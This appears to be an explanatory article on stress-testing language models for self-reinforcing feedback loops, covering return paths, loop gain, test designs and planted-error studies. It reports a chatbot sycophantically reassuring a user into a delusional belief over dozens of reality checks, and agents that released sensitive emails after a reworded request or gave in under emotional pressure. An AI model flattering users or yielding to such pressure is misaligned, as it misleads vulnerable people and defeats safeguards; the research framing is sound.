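# Stress-testing language models for self-reinforcing feedback loops

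## How a language model's output can come back to it as input

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces words that are likely to follow. Much of its output later returns to it as input. A chatbot's reply becomes part of the conversation it continues next, and text that a model wrote this year may end up in its successor's training data. When returned output makes more output of the same kind likely, the process is a self-reinforcing feedback loop. Evaluators stress-test models for such loops by deliberately introducing a fault, such as a false claim, and tracking whether it fades or grows over many rounds. The idea of feeding a system's output back as input is older than language models. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of the rating buttons in chatbots, traces it to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

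In May 2025 Allan Brooks, who ran a small business in Canada, began a 21-day conversation with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and came to believe that he had found a mathematical formula with limitless potential. Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune, puts the conversation at 300 hours and more than a million words. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reports that Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that he is now suing OpenAI. In outline, a user puts forward a mistaken idea, the chatbot endorses it, and the user becomes more certain and writes the next message accordingly, so the chatbot's endorsement affects its own later input.

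A chatbot's earlier endorsements matter because the model receives them again as input. The model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Its prompt is the text it receives, and its context window is the largest amount of text it can take in at once. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Technological folie à deux* that on every turn, the surrounding software sends the network the whole conversation so far, along with developer instructions that the user does not see. So when a user asks for a reality check, the model also receives its own earlier praise. Developers train the network in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. In post-training, they adjust it further using model conversations and people's ratings of its replies. Raters tend to like replies that agree with them, so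 post-training can produce sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

### Five return paths

The shortest way for a model's output to return as input is through its own context. Each word it writes becomes input for the next, so output can return within a fraction of a second, or hours later on long tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe an office task in which an agent (a model that acts through software tools) builds an interim table from a database but fails to exclude the deleted records. Every later analysis reuses the table, so the totals come out too high. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how the model, while playing Pokémon Blue, spent many hours looking for tea to give to a thirsty guard, although the tea exists only in later remakes of the game. Once such misinformation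 had spread through the model's written goals and summaries, it could "often take a very long time to undo".

In both examples the context carries a mistake forward, but neither shows that the mistake causes more like it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this point. The researchers obtained 390,447 chat messages from 19 people who had delusional episodes while using chatbots. They used software to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model in which every endorsement raises the odds of later ones by an amount that decays. A chatbot's influence on its own later messages halved after about 2.5 of those messages. Added up over whole conversations, this influence was the strongest in the model, and in roughly a quarter of the chatbot's messages it multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by more than seven.

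A second path goes through the user and takes minutes or days, or three weeks in Brooks's case. Mehta and colleagues estimated that influences on this path were shorter-lived. The chatbot's effect on the user halved in 0.8 of a user turn. The user's effect on the chatbot began more than four times as strong and halved in about half a chatbot turn. Short-lived influence can still build up if the next endorsement arrives before the last has worn off, but it fades if the gaps between endorsements are longer. A version of their statistical model without any influence from chatbot to user fitted the logs much worse. This evidence comes from timing alone, since nobody ran an experiment on these users, which would have been unethical. The users came largely from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them.

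This path can work even if the user isn't gullible. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Such a user might suspect a supplier of overcharging and ask a chatbot for examples. If the chatbot picks only invoices that fit her suspicion, and she assumes they are a representative sample, each one makes her more confident, even though the chatbot's selection guaranteed that it would fit.

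When several models work together, one model's output becomes another's prompt, and the reply comes back within seconds. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which a person triggered two agents on the OpenClaw system, and the agents then relayed messages to each other indefinitely. Neither agent had a check to stop the exchange.

Many agents write notes to a file or database and read them back in conversations days or months later. If an agent notes a wrong figure for a client's revenue, it can repeat the figure in every later report on that client and copy it from those reports back into its notes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes reading and writing as a loop in which one bad entry can pollute the store for many steps.

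The slowest path is through training data. For example, a model writes a web page with a wrong date, and a later model trains on that page. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, noted that developers were then training a new generation only "once a year or so". They also foresaw faster routes through fine-tuning on users' conversations and through continuous learning, in which each exchange adjusts the model directly. Output can also return through ratings, since a thumbs-up for a flattering reply can become a signal in post-training.

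### Gain

Whether a returned fault fades or grows depends on the gain, written g, which is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small disturbance. A disturbance here is whatever the tester has put in: an error, a false claim, pressure or random noise. In the simplest rule, the disturbance after a round equals g times the disturbance before it:

dₙ₊₁ = g × dₙ, and therefore dₙ = gⁿ × d₀.

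If the factor is below 1, the disturbance dies away, and if it is above 1, the disturbance grows. The same holds for linear systems with many interacting quantities. *Parcae* (2026), a paper on the design of looped networks, states that the largest factor determines the outcome in such systems. The table follows a disturbance of 1%, such as one wrong statement in a hundred. The last column shows what happens if a new 1% disturbance enters in every round.

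| Rounds | 1% once, g = 0.8 | 1% once, g = 1.1 | 1% every round, g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80% | 1.10% | 1.80% |
| 5 | 0.33% | 1.61% | 3.69% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 2.59% | 4.57% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 6.73% | 4.95% |
| 40 | 0.0001% | 45.3% | 5.00% |

If the same number of new errors enters each round and the gain g is below 1, the total settles at 1/(1 − g) times that number, or five times for g = 0.8. After ten rounds, this harmless case looks worse than the real loop beside it. A rising error rate is therefore poor evidence of a gain above 1 until we know whether the rise levels off.

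A test of a single round is weaker still, because it must distinguish 0.8% from 1.1%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), that takes about 16,000 trials of each system. After ten rounds the figures are 0.11% and 2.59%, and a few hundred trials are enough.

For the training path, one can sometimes calculate the gain from the training design. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) write the data for each round as a mixture, with a share λ from the current model and the rest from people. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) points out that in the ideal case of unlimited data, the next model reproduces the distribution of its training data. The model's distance from the human data is then multiplied by λ in each generation, so the gain is λ. Even with 90% model-made data, an error shrinks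 by a tenth each generation, but with 100% it never shrinks. Real training sets are finite, so they add new error in every generation, which is one source of model collapse, the loss of rare content and variety.

At g = 1.1 the simple rule would take the disturbance past 100% in round 49. A model's statements can't be more than 100% wrong, so growth must slow down before then, which is called saturation. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports saturation in a store of notes. The agent had ten notes about an invented company, nine of them with one digit of a figure changed. At each of 150 steps the software drew eight notes at random, asked the agent for the figure, and added the answer to the store. It never deleted anything, so the one true note stayed and the false share could not exceed 159 in 160. Of fifteen runs across five models, seven ended with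 mostly false notes, four of them within two notes of that ceiling. In the other eight, the false share fell to at most 31%. A single gain cannot describe such a store, because the chance of copying the false figure depends on how many of the eight notes contain it. The simple rule holds only for small disturbances near the state where they were measured.

Many feedback loops are useful. For example, a model that rereads its draft and corrects the arithmetic is using the loop through its own context to reduce errors. But correction can overshoot. A gain of −1.2 turns an error of 1% into one of 1.2% in the opposite direction, and then into one of 1.44% in the original direction. Whether errors grow therefore depends on the size of g, not its sign. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) derives limits of this kind for groups of models that check one another. One is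 that the strength of the correction times the size of each update must stay below 1, even with single-step verification.

### Incipient loops

An incipient loop is one whose disturbance is already growing but is still small enough to correct easily. Bringing the gain below 1 stops the growth but does not immediately remove the accumulated error. If the developers of the loop with g = 1.1 reduce its gain to 0.8 after ten rounds, the disturbance falls back below 1% within five more. If they do so after forty rounds, it takes eighteen more, and by then the errors may have spread to places the repair does not reach, such as a report somebody has already sent or a belief a user has acted on.

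Chen and colleagues tested the effect of timing by inserting fifteen correct notes into the 150 steps. With the correct notes first, 20% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 33% when the notes were spread evenly, 40% when they came last, and 47% when there were none. Each percentage rests on only fifteen runs, so the gap between early correction and none is four runs, but the order held when the researchers repeated the comparison with 220 runs per schedule. A correct note has more effect early because the store holds fewer notes. Adding one to ten notes, nine of them false, lowers the false share from 90% to 82%, while adding one to 150 notes with the same false share lowers it to 89.4%. Late correction would be less of a disadvantage if the store could delete notes. In a further trial with forty-five correct notes, 7% of runs ended mostly false when the notes came early and 47% when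 they came late, the same rate as with no correction.

### What testers put in

Testers provoke loops with three kinds of input. One is the adversarial prompt, which somebody writes to make the model fail. In one OpenClaw incident, an agent refused to "share" emails containing sensitive data but complied when asked to "forward" them. In another, an agent refused a series of requests, then gave in after sustained emotional pressure. The second incident is more relevant to loops because the conversation's own history contributed to the failure.

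Edge cases are legitimate, non-malicious inputs that are rare or extreme, at the limit of what the system was built for. For example, a pop-up banner may appear late and leave an agent acting on the wrong page, or a database's columns may have been renamed since the agent last read it. What users write can also be an edge case. Dohnány and colleagues point to the disordered language of some people in psychosis or mania, which differs from most of a model's training data. They speculate that it might push a chatbot into highly unusual output, much as a deliberate attack would, but they did not test this.

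In a test with noisy data, the tester adds a known share of errors or random changes and compares what went in with what comes out. In one batch of runs with the store of notes, Chen and colleagues began with one false note in ten, and 53% of the runs still ended with mostly false notes. The figure fell to 3% when the software chose notes by their similarity to the question instead of at random. The models were the same in both conditions, so such a test measures the combined gain of the model and the software that returns its output.

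## When a weakness found under stress is evidence of a loop

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven language models on six sets of forty medical cases. Each case had a tidy version and a stressed version, such as one closer to how patients talk. In one set, the patient's account conflicts with the clinical findings. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 33 of those forty cases correctly in the tidy version, then reversed its judgment on 9 of the 33 under stress. In five of those nine, the three other large models all stayed correct. In one case, the patient's blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol but the patient firmly denied drinking, and GPT-5 dropped the diagnosis.

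The result suggests that GPT-5 gives a patient's word too much weight. It is not evidence of a loop, because each answer came from a single prompt and no answer went back to the model. To get from such a failure to a self-reinforcing loop, a tester needs an argument in five steps:

1. The model fails when a tester plants a disturbance.
2. In ordinary use, the failed output returns to the model as input.
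3. Its return makes the same failure more likely.
4. That increase outruns correction by the model, its users and any other checks.
5. The fault will therefore grow.

### Objections to the argument

A model may fail under stress for reasons unrelated to the stress. GPT-5 reversed nine correct judgements but also corrected five of the seven cases it had got wrong in the tidy version, so its total fell only from 33 to 29. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time. DeepSeek's total rose from 34 to 38. The evidence for a difference between the two models is stronger, because DeepSeek reversed only two correct judgements, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. In the example pair that Shen and colleagues publish, the tidy version already contains the patient's false claim, so the two versions differ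 mainly in wording and tone. To show that the disturbance causes the failure, a tester has to run both versions of each case many times and count changes in both directions.

Even a real failure may never affect the model's later inputs. If a doctor discards a wrong diagnosis, it has no further effect on the model, but it returns if hospital software files it in the patient's record and gives the record to the model at the next visit. Testers can check for this by tracing faulty outputs through the logs and counting how many appear in later inputs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, did something similar for 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a language model to read each log in full. The median fault entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run.

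If the failed output returns to the context and more failures follow, it may not have caused them. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed attempt may have misled the agent, or the edit may have been difficult enough to fail again anyway. A tester can separate the two explanations by removing the failed output from the context and holding everything else fixed.

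Correction may also be strong enough to stop the loop. Suppose each faulty statement leads on average to 1.5 new ones in the next round, and users and checks remove 40% of those. The gain is then 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 and the fault dies away. If they remove only 30%, the gain is 1.05 and the fault grows. So the tester needs to know what share of faults users and checks remove in each round.

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate why correction matters. In the model, a run is clean, contaminated or beyond repair. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of becoming irreparable. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs are not yet beyond repair after 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, the figure is about 60%. In the real logs, 72% of the failed runs contained evidence against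 the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These figures may make correction look weaker than it is, because the sample includes only failed runs. Runs in which an agent acted on such evidence may have succeeded and so been left out.

A gain that starts above 1 may not stay there, because the fault can saturate or the user can lose interest and leave. The tester can check for this by using the early rounds to predict the later ones, then running the later rounds and comparing the results with the prediction.

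### Failures that resemble loops

Errors can accumulate without any feedback. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, regardless of what happened before, it has just under a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Toby Ord proposed a model of this kind in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task has a 25% chance of finishing a task twice as long. He later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate probably falls during a task.

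In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that a curve of success against task length cannot show whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Agents tend to fail the hard ones early, so the remaining runs are mostly on easy tasks and the average failure rate falls, even if the rate within each task is constant or rising. Running each task several times helps, because agreement between runs shows how much the tasks differ. Zhao applied this to data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For five leading models in one release of the data, the results pointed to a rising rate, under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In the next release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Zhao concludes that experimenters need to observe the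 same task at several lengths. Even a rising rate would not establish a loop, since the last part of a task may be harder.

Long inputs cause a different kind of decline. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. A conversation gets longer with every round, so a model can do steadily worse in a loop test even when none of the output fed back to it is faulty.

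An outside change that raises the error rate during a test can look like a loop. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general-purpose rules to the prompt of a small model that answers questions from supplied documents, and the number of answers that met the citation and content requirements fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Providers also update models without notice. A tester can detect such changes by asking the model the same questions in fresh conversations at regular intervals. If those answers also get worse, the cause is not the history of any one conversation. It could still be a loop through training data, so the tester also needs a record of the model's version.

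The severity of a weakness also doesn't show whether it is part of a loop. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of one agent system, the model provider's content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. This fault was serious and frequent, but it ended the run, so its gain within the run was zero.

### What each kind of test can support

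A single-shot test gives the model one input and scores one output, as in the medical study. In a replay test, the model receives a fixed or edited history and the tester scores only its next output. A closed-loop test runs for many rounds, and the model's own outputs affect its later inputs.

| Step in the argument | Single-shot test | Replay test | Closed-loop test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails under a disturbance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
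| The failed output returns in use | No | No, the tester supplies it | Only with the software used in practice |
| Its return makes the failure likelier | No | Yes, for the next output | Yes, with a control |
| The increase outruns correction | No | Only correction in the next output | Yes, if users and checks are realistic |
| The fault grows | No | No | Yes, for the rounds tested |

Replay tests have the advantage of giving every model the same history, but that history may not resemble what the model would have produced. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models call software functions in conversation, supplies the correct earlier turns each time and warns that a model can imitate them and score too well on later ones. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) states the general problem formally. The risk in use is an average over the replies the model itself tends to produce, and one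 generally can't calculate it from a fixed collection of other replies.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of running 200 matched tests in which a user's requirements change during a conversation. Models passed 32.5% when they received a prewritten conversation and wrote only the last reply. They passed 35.0% when the user's messages were fixed but the models wrote all their own replies, and 36.5% when a simulated user (a language model instructed to play the user) reacted to them. The choice of test changed the average pass rate by only 4 percentage points at most.

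Individual verdicts depend heavily on which model wrote the earlier conversation. The researchers picked cases in which one model had passed and another had failed, then swapped the conversations up to the last message. Models that had failed now passed 62.5% of the time, and models that had passed now failed 60.4% of the time. A model given its own earlier conversation always received the same verdict as before. The rates do not apply to all conversations, because the researchers chose cases where the verdicts differed. Still, a tester who uses another model's conversation history may measure a return path that the tested model would never create.

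### A procedure for measuring a loop

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the deference in the medical study could reinforce itself. The tester first identifies the return path: the model writes a note after each visit, the software files it, and the model reads the file at the next visit. From this path, the tester can work out which software the test must include and how long a round is.

Next, the tester needs an undisturbed baseline, with the same patients and the same number of visits but no false denials. Without one, the tester would blame the disturbance for decline that happens anyway. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared giving five models a complete instruction at once with giving it in pieces over several turns. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.137 to 0.224 lower when the instruction came in pieces, although nobody had planted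 an error.

The baseline should also cover basic competence, because a model that takes in very little may appear stable. In the contradiction cases, a compressed version of the Qwen3 model reversed only 2 of 38 correct judgements, but it scored 1.06 against GPT-5's 4.98 on a measure of how well models extract facts from noisy accounts. Shen and colleagues conclude that it appears stable because it lacks judgement. That conclusion fits poorly with its 37 correct answers out of 40 under contradiction, but basic competence is still worth checking.

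The tester then increases the dose of the disturbance in steps. The patient might mention once that he doesn't drink, then insist on it, then bring a relative who agrees. If the response roughly doubles when the dose doubles, the tester can describe the loop with a single gain. If there is no response up to some dose and a large response above it, the loop has a threshold. Shen and colleagues used only one dose in their noise test, 30–50% irrelevant material, so their result doesn't show whether the response was proportional or had a threshold.

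With each dose, the tester closes the loop by filing the model's notes and returning them at later visits. A matched control keeps the patients, the number of visits and the false denials, but breaks the loop by replacing the model's earlier notes with neutral text. Li and colleagues built such a control by replacing every earlier reply from the model with "Acknowledged." and asking for the final reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041), so the model's own replies had done slight harm on average. But the average hides larger effects on some tasks. The replacement raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls and lowered them by 0.133 on programming, where the earlier replies evidently helped.

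The neutral text has to be as long as the text it replaces, or the control also shortens the input. On a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated the placeholder until it was as long as the reply it replaced. Scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version, so length did not explain the effect. The kind of filler also matters, because a badly chosen one could produce a larger difference than the loop itself. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that a small model scored 59.1% on a multiple-choice exam without filler and 57.5% with 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of neutral text. It scored 53.9% when the researchers hid that text from the model but kept its positions, and 36.0% when they used blank space instead.

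Keeping the number of rounds the same rules out another explanation, that repetition alone changes the result. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), models translated requirements into formal logic and received corrections over several rounds. When the researchers replaced each correction with a generic message to try again, accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points lower. In that useful loop, the content of the feedback made a difference beyond the effect of extra attempts.

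The last step is to estimate the gain. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) describes a direct way to do this for loops inside a network. The researchers add noise to the network's internal state, measure the distance between the noisy and clean runs at each pass, and divide each distance by the first. The ratio grew in some designs and shrank in others. For the hospital, the corresponding distance is the difference in error rates between disturbed and undisturbed patients.

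Say the undisturbed error rate stays at 10%, while the disturbed rate is 20% at the first visit and 26% at the sixth. The excess grows from 10 points to 16 over five rounds, a gain of (16/10)^(1/5), or 1.10, per round. With 400 patients in each group, and treating visits as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.98 to 1.24, so the excess might be shrinking. With 1,600 in each group, it runs from 1.04 to 1.17. Visits by the same patient are related, but testers can allow for this by resampling whole patient histories with replacement and recalculating the gain thousands of times.

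Even the narrower interval is misleading if the patient repeats the denial at every visit. If the excess in the control stays at 10 points, the denial itself accounts for 10 points at each visit, and a gain of only 0.375 fits the same figures, since 10/(1 − 0.375) = 16. By the twelfth visit, the excess would be 28 points with a gain of 1.10 but still 16 with a gain of 0.375.

### Artificial stress and instability from within

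Critics of stress tests say that artificial pressure exaggerates danger, and they are right about how often failures occur. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), methods that adapted their prompts to the model's replies produced the unwanted behaviour in 45%, 19% and 77% of attempts on three tasks, while a fixed set of older test conversations for one of the tasks had a success rate close to zero on newer models. None of these rates measures how often ordinary users will see a failure, because the adaptive methods search for failures and the older conversations do not respond to the model. Chen and colleagues describe TurnFlow as a stress test, not an estimate of how common such conversations are. Shen and colleagues likewise say that nobody has yet calibrated their scores against established clinical safety thresholds.

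The complaint is weaker when applied to the gain, which describes what happens once a fault is present, however rare the fault is. Testers can also start with doses as small as those in real use. Extrapolating from large doses is risky because they can push a model into behaviour that small doses never cause. To estimate total harm, testers would still have to multiply by how often such faults appear in usage logs.

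The opposite complaint is that external disturbances miss the instability that a model produces by itself. In one TurnFlow conversation, for example, a beginner asks for help with a spreadsheet to track stock, then for barcode scanning, then for supplier links and demand forecasts. Each request is reasonable, but by the end the user wants a large business system within a couple of months. The tested model recognised the complexity and still supplied a schedule. Nine models passed an average of 24.6% of conversations of this type. When Chen and colleagues put all the requirements into a single prompt, models passed many of the cases they had consistently failed. The researchers suspect that the models' intermediate commitments had overridden the user's constraints, although combining the messages also removed the gradual disclosure of requirements.

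This is the more serious complaint for anyone looking for loops, because usage logs can't correct for a loop that the test never triggered. Long undisturbed runs partly address it, since a gain above 1 will also amplify the model's own random mistakes, but they are slow. If such a mistake occurs in one conversation in 200, a thousand undisturbed conversations will contain about five. Planting an error is faster, but the planted error may fade where one of the model's own would have grown. Testers can reduce that risk by planting errors that the model made in undisturbed runs.

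## Planting errors in a model's own history

A tester can find out whether a model's mistakes cause further mistakes by running a replay test with errors planted in the model's earlier replies. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with a long series of small sums. The models made more errors when their context already contained more of them, a tendency the researchers call self-conditioning.

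### The running-sum task

At the start of the conversation, the model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one or more of the words, looks up their values, adds them to the running total and replies with the new total. For example, if the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the reply should be 57. If the next two are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the reply should be −39.

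A model that fails at a long piece of work may have planned badly, lacked a fact, or slipped while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only the slips, so they kept the task easy and supplied both the plan (the words in each turn) and the knowledge (the dictionary). They tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and three sizes of Google's Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion. In the main runs, the models received one word per turn and had to reply with the total immediately, without writing out any working.

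One wrong total makes every later total wrong, even if the model makes no further mistakes. To avoid counting the same mistake many times, the researchers checked whether the model had added the right amount to its own previous total. In the example, if the model replies 67 instead of 57, its next reply counts as correct if it is −29. If the error rate on this measure rises, the model is making new mistakes more often, which is what a test for self-conditioning needs to detect.

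### The baseline without a loop

If every step succeeds with the same probability p, as in the model that Toby Ord proposed, the chance of completing H steps without a mistake is p multiplied by itself H times. Setting that equal to a target success rate s gives

pᴴ = s, and therefore H = ln s / ln p.

For a success rate of one half and an accuracy of 99%, H is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about the 69 steps mentioned earlier. H is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. When accuracy is already high, cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies H by about ten, which is why Sinha and colleagues argue that small gains in accuracy can matter a great deal.

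All the models except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, the largest Qwen3, had made an error in more than half its runs by turn 15. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if it got at most about 95.5% of steps right. The turn-by-turn scores show directly that accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

The models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when asked only to look up values or only to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers directly and asked to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. It fell much faster when they had to look up the values and keep the total at the same time.

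### Editing the history

A model's accuracy might fall during a conversation because the conversation gets longer or because the model's mistakes accumulate in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past replies with software-written replies in the same format and controlled what share of them was wrong.

In one version, every past reply was correct, so the model had no errors to imitate and any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 came from the length of the context. The other versions had the same number of turns, but some past replies were wrong. Any further drop at turn 100 came from those errors.

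Even with a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. The first drop was smaller in larger models. Three very large models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but their accuracy also fell steadily as the researchers planted more errors.

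Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from pre-training on text prediction, because a record full of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, so their size would not protect them.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, looked for a mechanism with a much smaller edit. In 22 open models, he set one earlier reply to "Yes" or "No" and measured how the model's next answer shifted. A typical pair of questions was "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Removing a single pattern in the model's internal activity left at most 17% of the shift. How the model used the pattern varied, however, and changing the developer's instructions reversed its influence in one model. The experiment shows that an earlier reply can steer a later one when nobody has asked the model to be consistent. Its questions concern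 opinions and categories, so it doesn't explain why wrong sums lead to more wrong sums.

### Reading an error curve

An edited-history test produces a curve of the next error rate against the error rate in the history. In principle, the curve can predict where a model's errors will settle when it runs by itself. Here is an invented example in which the curve is a straight line:

next error rate = 2% + 0.5 × past error rate.

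With a clean history, the model errs 2% of the time. If 2% of its history is wrong, it errs 3% of the time, and if 3% is wrong, it errs 3.5% of the time. The increases get smaller and the rate settles at 4%, because 2% + 0.5 × 4% = 4%. The settling point is the starting rate divided by 1 minus the slope (the slope here is 0.5), as it is when new errors enter a loop every round. This holds as long as the slope is below 1 and the result is at most 100%.

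The table keeps the starting rate at 2% and varies the slope. Its last column assumes that the model begins with no history and then responds to the share of errors in its whole history.

| Slope | Error rate settles at | Error rate after 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 3.9% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 7.3% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 9.4% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 10.7% |
| 0.98 | 100% | 11.7% |

As the slope approaches 1, the error rate at which the model settles approaches 100%, but the model takes a very long time to get there. Each new error barely changes the average of a long history, so after 100 turns a model heading for 20% errors looks much like one heading for 100%. Instead of waiting thousands of turns, the tester can fill half the history with errors and see whether the next error rate is above or below 50%. If it is below, a model that reached 50% errors would tend to recover.

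The published curves allow only part of this analysis. More errors in the history led to more errors at turn 100, so the slope is positive. But Sinha and colleagues plot the accuracies without listing them, and they don't estimate a slope or a settling point. The starting rate also changes during a conversation, because length itself lowers accuracy, so a curve measured at turn 100 may not hold at turn 1,000.

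It is also unclear whether the share of past errors is the right quantity. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a formula in which every past error adds a fixed amount to the chance of the next one, however long the history is. The error rate then grows by a constant percentage at each step and never levels off. If the starting rate is 2% and each past error adds 5 percentage points, the formula passes 100% at step 82. The paper offers the formula as a rough intuition and does not fit it to data.

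A tester can't tell from turn 100 alone whether harm depends on the share of errors or their number, because a tenth of 99 past replies is always about ten errors. The tester could distinguish the two by planting the same share of errors in the histories before turn 50 and turn 100, then subtracting the decline found at each turn with a correct history. The remaining harm should be about equal at both turns if the share matters, and about twice as large at turn 100 if the number matters.

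### What helped and what did not

Thinking before answering had the largest effect. Some models can write out their working before they reply, and the software usually deletes that working from the history afterwards. With this mode on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Developers train such models by rewarding correct answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the context. The models also didn't refer to their earlier answers in their working, so the wrong totals were unlikely to have much influence on the new one.

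Gemma3 models told to work step by step still made more errors as the share of planted errors in their history rose, even when each past reply included matching step-by-step working.

Thinking also gives less protection when the earlier attempt concerns the same problem. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave reasoning models a problem with a wrong draft solution and told them to check the draft before solving the problem afresh. On four sets of competition mathematics, the draft lowered the average accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 50.7% to 17.5%. GPT-5 fell only from 86.0% to 83.1% and Gemini 3 Pro from 95.8% to 94.0%. Each set had between 10 and 21 problems, so the two smaller drops may be due to chance. Most of the open models stayed below their normal accuracy even when told outright that the draft was wrong. An error within the reasoning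 can also carry through to the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted a mistake in the middle of a correct chain of reasoning, and 28% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer.

Gemma3 with 12 billion parameters also kept going for longer when the software showed it only the most recent turns, and the shortest windows worked best. In this task, the model needs only the last total from earlier turns. Most conversations need more history than that, but they may need less than they get. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* found that in real conversations, models could often give replies of comparable quality with as little as a tenth of the context. One reason is that 36.4% of users' messages made sense on their own.

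Asking the models to verify their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Majority voting, which samples several answers and keeps the most common one, improved accuracy only slightly. All the answers come from the same context, so voting can remove random errors but not a bias they share.

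Larger models completed more turns, but as the edited histories had shown, their extra size did not make them less sensitive to errors.

### An error that persists without spreading

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) followed up this work by testing the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with thinking switched off, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed, copy a code, add two numbers and report any code it had already seen. It never got the count wrong in 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps.

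Serval then changed one past reply so that its count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When the software inserted the true count before each later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

The planted error persisted but did not grow. The count stayed exactly ten too high, which is a gain of 1, because the model correctly added one each time. On Sinha and colleagues' measure, the planted error would have caused no further errors. An error that persists can do a lot of damage without being self-reinforcing, so a tester needs to score separately whether the final value is right and whether each new step is right given the previous value.

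In another part of the study, Serval planted no errors but inserted irrelevant text before every message. The count now went wrong in all 20 runs, and on one of the two computers, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong count. The irrelevant text caused counting errors, which the model then usually carried forward.

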